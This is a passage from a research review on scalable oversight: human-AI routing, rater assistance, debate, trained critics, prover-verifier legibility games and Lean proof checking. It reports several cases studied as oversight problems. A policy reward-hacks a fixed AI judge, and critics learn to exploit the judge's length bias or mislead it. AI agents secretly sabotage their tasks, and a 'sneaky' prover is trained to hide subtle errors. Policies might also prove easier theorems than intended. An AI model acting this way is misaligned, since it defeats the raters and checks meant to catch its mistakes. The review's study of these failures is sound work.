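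The earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% shouldn't all be credited to the quotations, because the unaided raters were newcomers and the aided raters might have had practice. When both groups came from the same wave, the quotations added only 0.2 points. The third wave collected fewer verdicts per sentence, which makes its majority votes less accurate, but this affected all the groups equally.

A developer could easily repeat this mistake by testing an assistant on new raters in the first round and still using it in the tenth. The sentences and the assistant were the same in every wave, so the raters' improvement was enough to make neutral help harmful. In an RLHF project, the policy would also change. The safest approach is to withhold the help from a random sample of items in every round and compare raters' accuracy with and without it.

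### A wider range of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether these results extend beyond fact-checking. Rishub Jain, who co-led the Google DeepMind study, also directed this one. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including logic puzzles, graduate-level science, reading comprehension and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They dropped one source from the main analysis because the AI answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 634 of the remaining 1,586 questions to set the routing rules and the other 952 to test them.

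The AI rater was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the human raters were 420 people recruited online. On the test questions, people were right 43.5% of the time individually and 49.9% by majority vote, compared with 68.9% for the AI. The best routing rule reached 69.3%. It got four more questions right than the AI did, out of 952, which is far too few to rule out chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing could have raised accuracy by 8.9 points. The routing rules missed almost all of this gain because the AI's confidence didn't show where it needed help. On the deception transcripts, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On one set, in which AI agents secretly sabotaged their assigned tasks, it was highly confident but right only 59% of the time.

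Other clues might work better than confidence. In another set of transcripts, an AI tutor tried to get its user to do something unsafe. People tended to notice social manipulation, such as steering the conversation towards someone's email address, while the AI rater tended to notice suspicious links. A developer could send people the transcripts that involve social manipulation, if it can identify them beforehand. Xu and colleagues didn't test this rule, and they based their description of these differences on a small number of transcripts.

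They also tested two forms of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. In one, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

Most of the benefit came from questions the AI got right. Accuracy on those rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be chance. When the AI was wrong, raters still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but unaided people did no better on the same questions, so on average the suggestions didn't make raters less accurate. The suggestions mainly moved raters towards answers the developer already had.

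In the other form of assistance, the AI split each question into about nine parts, sent people the parts where its confidence was below 80%, and then combined all the answers into one. This raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on questions that require looking up several separate facts. Accuracy on reading comprehension rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people contributed almost nothing to that gain because the AI answered nearly every part itself.

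Splitting led to a wrong final answer on every deception transcript. In one, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get its user to click a malicious link. The model split the transcript into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. A rater who answers the parts correctly can't make up for a missing part that the verdict depends on. Each source contributed only 4 to 46 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the reason for the failure is clear from the transcripts.

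### Why the two studies differ

The formula for the gain from routing explains most of the difference. Routing helps only if people are better than the AI on the items they receive, and in the broader study they were not.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People, all items (majority vote) | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, items where the AI was least confident (majority vote) | 71.3% | 35.2% |
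| AI, the same items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Gain from routing over the AI alone | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

An ordinary person with a search engine can often settle whether a single sentence is true, even when the AI is confused by its sources. But many of Xu and colleagues' questions were difficult for everyone, so the AI's low confidence showed that a question was hard, but not that a person would do better. Their raters weren't specialists, who might have done better on the science questions.

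One source in the broader study provides a check on this explanation, because people could answer its questions by searching the web, much like the earlier fact-checking task. On those 180 questions, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as in the earlier study. The gain is only three questions, but that is three of the four that routing gained in total.

The studies also used different AI models, and only Xu and colleagues measured the gain on data they had not used to set the thresholds. These differences may explain some of the gap, but the type of task probably matters more. A developer should therefore expect routing to help with some of a policy's outputs and not others.

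### Raters who hear both sides

Debate is meant to prevent over-reliance by giving the rater a reason to doubt each answer. Two AI models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

Early experiments on debate with human judges had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer reading questions. In 2023, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but much of that advantage may have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

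Two newer studies with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used several forms of debate to test 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror-image life. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer.

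| | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The single adviser could be very persuasive. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of the judges were still right at the end.

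The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' study overstates how much debate helped judges recognise the truth. They designed the study so that about half the judges would start with a false belief about the topic, and the group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debates had only made people doubt their first answer and guess, accuracy would still have risen to 50%. The more relevant gain is therefore from 50% to the final 57.6%, which is modest. Rahman and colleagues' judges started above 50%, so their smaller gain is better evidence that debate helps people recognise the truth.

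Combining judges' votes helped too. In Carro and colleagues' study, votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. So developers who collect several verdicts on an item should probably keep them independent.

In both studies, the single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side and was wrong about half the time. This makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. A policy late in training is usually right, so a rater who simply trusts it will do well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic baseline in *Confirmation bias*. They told people that the AI was right most but not all of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban.

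In the first experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had simply accepted the model's answers. The half who first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Both groups were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer unread, although a developer would still learn something if the raters' mistakes differed from the AI's.

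Jain and colleagues found the same trade-off in their version of debate, which showed raters two complete fact-checks with opposite verdicts. Raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. They had twice as much to read as in any other condition, and the model wasn't trained to argue both sides, so a better version might have helped more.

### Does the help keep pace?

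When a policy improves, a developer can usually use it to build a better assistant for raters. Whether this is enough depends on whether the assistant gets better at finding errors as fast as the policy gets better at hiding them, and on whether people can still tell when the assistant is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues found reason for doubt when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people working alone. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the success may have come from people simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

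The closest test of giving raters help during training used an AI judge instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and supplied the reward. The researchers never updated the judge, and they used the correct answers only to measure the judge's accuracy.

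Without help, the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers as training went on. The policy earned more reward while solving fewer problems. The judge never changed, so the decline must have come from changes in the policy's solutions. This is direct evidence that training can make outputs harder for a fixed judge to assess.

The researchers then had the policy also act as a critic that argued against each solution. The critic earned reward when the judge rejected the solution, and training improved both roles together. With this help, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's best score rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers. The score also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

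The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no limit on length, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a set length, which was never more than 150 words, although this can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error. They describe another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made the policy more accurate but critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The help can therefore get worse during training for the same reason the answers can, and a developer needs to monitor both.

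Elasky and colleagues' results suggest monitoring whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They tested critics with five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems, without training any of the models. For three pairs, the critic lowered the judge's false approval rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its false alarm rate. For the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when both conditions were met. Letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing.

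Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could run the same test on human raters in each round. The developer would compare the critic's accuracy with that of unaided raters on outputs with gold labels, then plant some false critiques to see whether raters reject them. If raters accept most of the false critiques, a better critic will make their verdicts more accurate on average, but the raters will be adding little judgment of their own.

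### When the assistant and the policy share blind spots

Developers often build the assistant from the same model as the policy, or a closely related one, so the assistant may miss the policy's errors. Xu and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of AI oversight but don't measure it.

Training could make shared blind spots more important even if the assistant gets no worse. Suppose unaided raters catch 70% of all errors. With an assistant, they catch 90% of the errors it recognises but only 50% of those it doesn't, because its approval reassures them. Training then removes most of the errors that the assistant recognises and fewer of the others:

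| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the assistant recognises | 200 | 10 |
| Errors it doesn't recognise | 100 | 20 |
| Errors caught without help | 210 of 300 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Errors caught with help | 230 of 300 (77%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The assistant goes from useful to harmful, although neither it nor the raters have changed. These figures are invented, but the drop from 70% to 50% is similar to what Jain and colleagues observed when raters saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning.

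An AI assistant can help a judge even when the same model produced the work being judged. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote both the solutions and the critiques, and the critiques still helped. A model can apparently find some of its own mistakes when it checks for them. But its critiques won't alert the judge to mistakes it can't recognise even when checking.

Adding more copies of an AI rater doesn't solve this either. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic and had them discuss a debate in panels. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly after discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of seven drawn from several companies' models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the mix of models. Using an assistant from a different developer is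 still a sensible precaution, though models trained on similar data may make some of the same mistakes.

Human raters are most valuable for finding errors that every model misses, but routing by confidence can hide those errors from them, because an item never reaches a person if the AI rater is confidently wrong about it. A developer can look for such errors by sending people a random sample of the items on which the AI rater is confident. If 2% of the AI's verdicts on those items are wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about ten errors. The raters should judge the items without seeing the AI's verdict, since seeing it would encourage them to repeat the mistake they are meant to find.

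## Making answers easier to check

A developer can train the policy to write more legible answers, meaning answers that a person can more easily check for correctness. One method for doing this helped people judge solutions to school mathematics problems, but it made the policy less accurate. There is little evidence about harder tasks. For programs and mathematical proofs, a computer can do much of the checking, but people still have to decide whether it checked the right thing.

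### Correct solutions that people can't follow

Training a model only to get answers right can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were long and largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

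The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. People could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model had written them, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. The results section charts their accuracy without exact figures, but OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that errors nearly doubled. Accuracy fell furthest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a rater's check matters most.

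People saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, so rarer errors can't explain this result. Changes in the raters are also an unlikely cause, since the same people judged every stage and nobody worked for more than four hours. The strict time limit probably made the effect larger than it would be if raters could work at their own pace.

### How prover-verifier training works

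To make answers easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues train the policy, which they call the prover, to convince a much weaker model, the verifier. The verifier stands in for a person who couldn't solve the problem alone. Its initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

Each round begins by training the verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong solutions to the same problem. This is much like training a reward model, but it uses known answers instead of raters' choices.

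The researchers then train the prover on a separate set of problems, giving it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it is instructed to hide a subtle flaw and earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

The next verifier is trained on solutions from both roles. A trick that fooled one verifier no longer works on the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another. The helpful prover has to write solutions that a stricter verifier will accept.

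In the most successful version, the reward depends on v, the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for the same problem and role:

| Role and score | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, above average | +v | −v |
| Sneaky, above average | −v | +v |
| Either role, at or below average | −1 | −1 |

The bottom row applies even to correct solutions in the helpful role, which earn nothing unless they are also convincing. A version that put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise those styles instead of the errors.

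The trained models are meant to have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, no matter how a prover of the same kind tries to fool it.

Soundness limits false approvals for every possible strategy, which is a much stronger requirement than a low average false approval rate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper about people who check a model's answers and sometimes make mistakes, draws this distinction. A rater who approves only 2% of wrong answers is still vulnerable if a policy can learn to produce answers like those 2%.

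Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the game, the players' best strategies have both properties. Real models only approximate this, so they trained new sneaky provers to attack each verifier. After the first round, no attack on a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Some attacks on a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size still worked several rounds later.

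The verifier also had to be neither too weak nor too strong. A verifier one ten-thousandth the prover's size made training unstable, and one the same size as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Different training settings might have fixed these problems.

### Did people benefit?

The verifier was only a stand-in for human judges, so the main experiment tested whether people found the solutions easier to judge. It collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well as they had with the starting model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems.

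People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people had one minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue or boredom could therefore explain the decline, although practice should have made them more accurate.

The solutions suggest that the errors became harder to find. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round calculated 5 × 9 as 36, which a rater could spot without rereading the question. One from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15, then correctly calculated 5 × 15 = 75. A rater who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted it.

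The method also produces a model that can write subtle errors on request. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using these errors to train AI critics. A developer could also plant them in the answers that raters check.

The sneaky role may be essential. In another version, the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as in ordinary RLHF. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. This result is weak evidence because it comes from the same flawed pilot.

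### The cost in correctness

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correctness, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

Such a large loss can cancel out the benefit of easier checking. Suppose raters misjudge 30% of hard-to-read solutions, whether right or wrong, and 15% of legible ones. These rates are invented, but the ratio is close to the one OpenAI reported. For 1,000 solutions, the results would be:

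| Policy | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% correct, hard to read | 560 | 60 |
| 60% correct, legible | 510 | 60 |
| 80% correct, legible | 680 | 30 |

Raters accept as many wrong solutions from the legible policy in the second row as from the hard-to-read one, because the legible policy makes twice as many mistakes. Legibility therefore helps only if it doesn't reduce accuracy much.

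Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver purely for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the answers. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar.

On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. A single prover trained in roughly the original way was right only 22.3% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of using a separate solver and translator, because the single prover had no space to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its poor score.

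A translator that keeps the solver's answers also keeps its mistakes, which here made up 43% of the total. Training discourages the translator from making these mistakes persuasive by penalising it when a wrong solution convinces the verifier. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they didn't test whether people could judge them more accurately. A good translation also doesn't have to show how the solver found its answer, which would be a problem for someone investigating how the model reasons but not for a rater who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

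Both studies used school mathematics problems with known answers. A developer that already knows the correct answers doesn't need raters to check the model's. The method is useful for training only if a policy that learns to write clearly on such problems also writes clearly on problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped it would but didn't test this. They also note that some correct judgments, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words.

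### Has newer models' reasoning become harder to follow?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train this reasoning mostly by rewarding correct answers. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model with the same kind of reward, its solutions became unintelligible, so the reasoning of better models might be harder to follow.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this with weaker models as the readers. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models with downloadable weights, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests. They showed two small models a growing portion of each piece and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. Reasoning scored well if it helped early on, not just at the end.

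More accurate models tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness to the small models. A rank correlation calculated from the paper's overall rankings is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with 12 models.

Reasoning can also be hard to check because it is too long or skips steps, and fixing one problem may worsen the other. Google's Gemma-3-12B came seventh for helpfulness with an average of 686 tokens, while Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B came second with 5,716. A small model can read 5,716 tokens in moments, but a person would need about a quarter of an hour.

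The scores helped predict whether weaker models could verify reasoning about mathematics and logic, though less so for reasoning that depended on facts. But Roytburg and colleagues didn't test people, and they compared different models instead of successive versions of one. They also left out the leading closed models, whose makers release only summaries of the reasoning. So it is unclear whether reasoning has become harder for raters to follow.

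### Quotations and tests

An answer can also come with something that makes it easier to check, such as a quotation from a source. A program can confirm almost instantly that the quoted words appear in the source. This would expose invented quotations like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and raters could spend their time on what the quotation means. Quotations were also the form of AI help that worked best in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

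A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose an answer says that a drug is safe in pregnancy and quotes a report that "no harmful effects were found", but the report's next sentence says that only 12 women took the drug. The quotation would pass the automatic check, and the rater would have to read the surrounding text to judge whether the source supports the claim. If a developer rewards a policy for quotations just because they match the source, the policy may learn to choose misleading ones.

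A rater can use software tests to check what a program does, even when its code is too tangled to read. But the tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. Wen and colleagues' programming task had an average of 34 tests per problem. If a program fails on 1% of possible inputs, 34 random tests will miss the fault about 71% of the time. A developer would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it.

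A proof can show that a program is correct for every possible input. In *Lean*, a March talk, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, in the language Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved it correct for all inputs.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language and a tool for writing mathematical proofs. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that recent AI models have made it practical for mathematicians to verify their own papers in Lean. An author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to follow the proof, so a better policy can write longer and stranger proofs without making them harder to check.

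Unless answers are made easier to check, checking them depends on experts. OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that experts needed to review such proofs to establish whether they were correct.

The company's next big release was far too large for experts to review quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 without any.

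OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but the kernel would reject a step that depended on it.

None of the three papers that failed had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the code prevented errors, because all three failed for the same reason and 55% of the papers had no code. The stronger reason to trust a Lean proof is that the kernel checks every step.

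### What people must still judge

An author can leave a gap in Lean code by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step, which leaves everything that relies on that step unproved. Authors can also add their own assumptions, or use a shortcut that hands part of the checking to other software. Readers can search for all of these automatically. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* did so for results OpenAI had published earlier in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and found none of these problems in the ten main files. But according to the Xena post, in many cases, including the October release, nobody had yet run such tests systematically.

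The kernel can have bugs too. De Moura, who created Lean, says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have become very good at finding these bugs. Lean's developers responded by making it easy to recheck a proof with several independent kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

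Joachim Breitner, the engineer who supervised this work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people had worried that AI agents would exploit a bug in the kernel instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless explicitly told to.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2. If someone instead writes "differ by at most 2" in Lean and forgets to require that the two primes be different, every prime forms a valid pair with itself. The theorem then follows from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not show that there are infinitely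 many twin primes.

Noze points out that a mistake like this produces no error message, so a person has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. They also have to check the definitions the statement uses. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, but reading it correctly may take someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

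During training, a policy that writes both a statement and its proof could earn reward by proving something easier than the developer intended. It is safer for people to write and check the statement before the policy sees the problem. Similarly, someone has to decide what "correct" means for a program before a policy can prove that the program is correct.

A valid proof of the right statement can still be unimportant or badly explained. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. Most of what raters judge in RLHF, such as whether advice is sensible or a summary is fair, has no formal statement.
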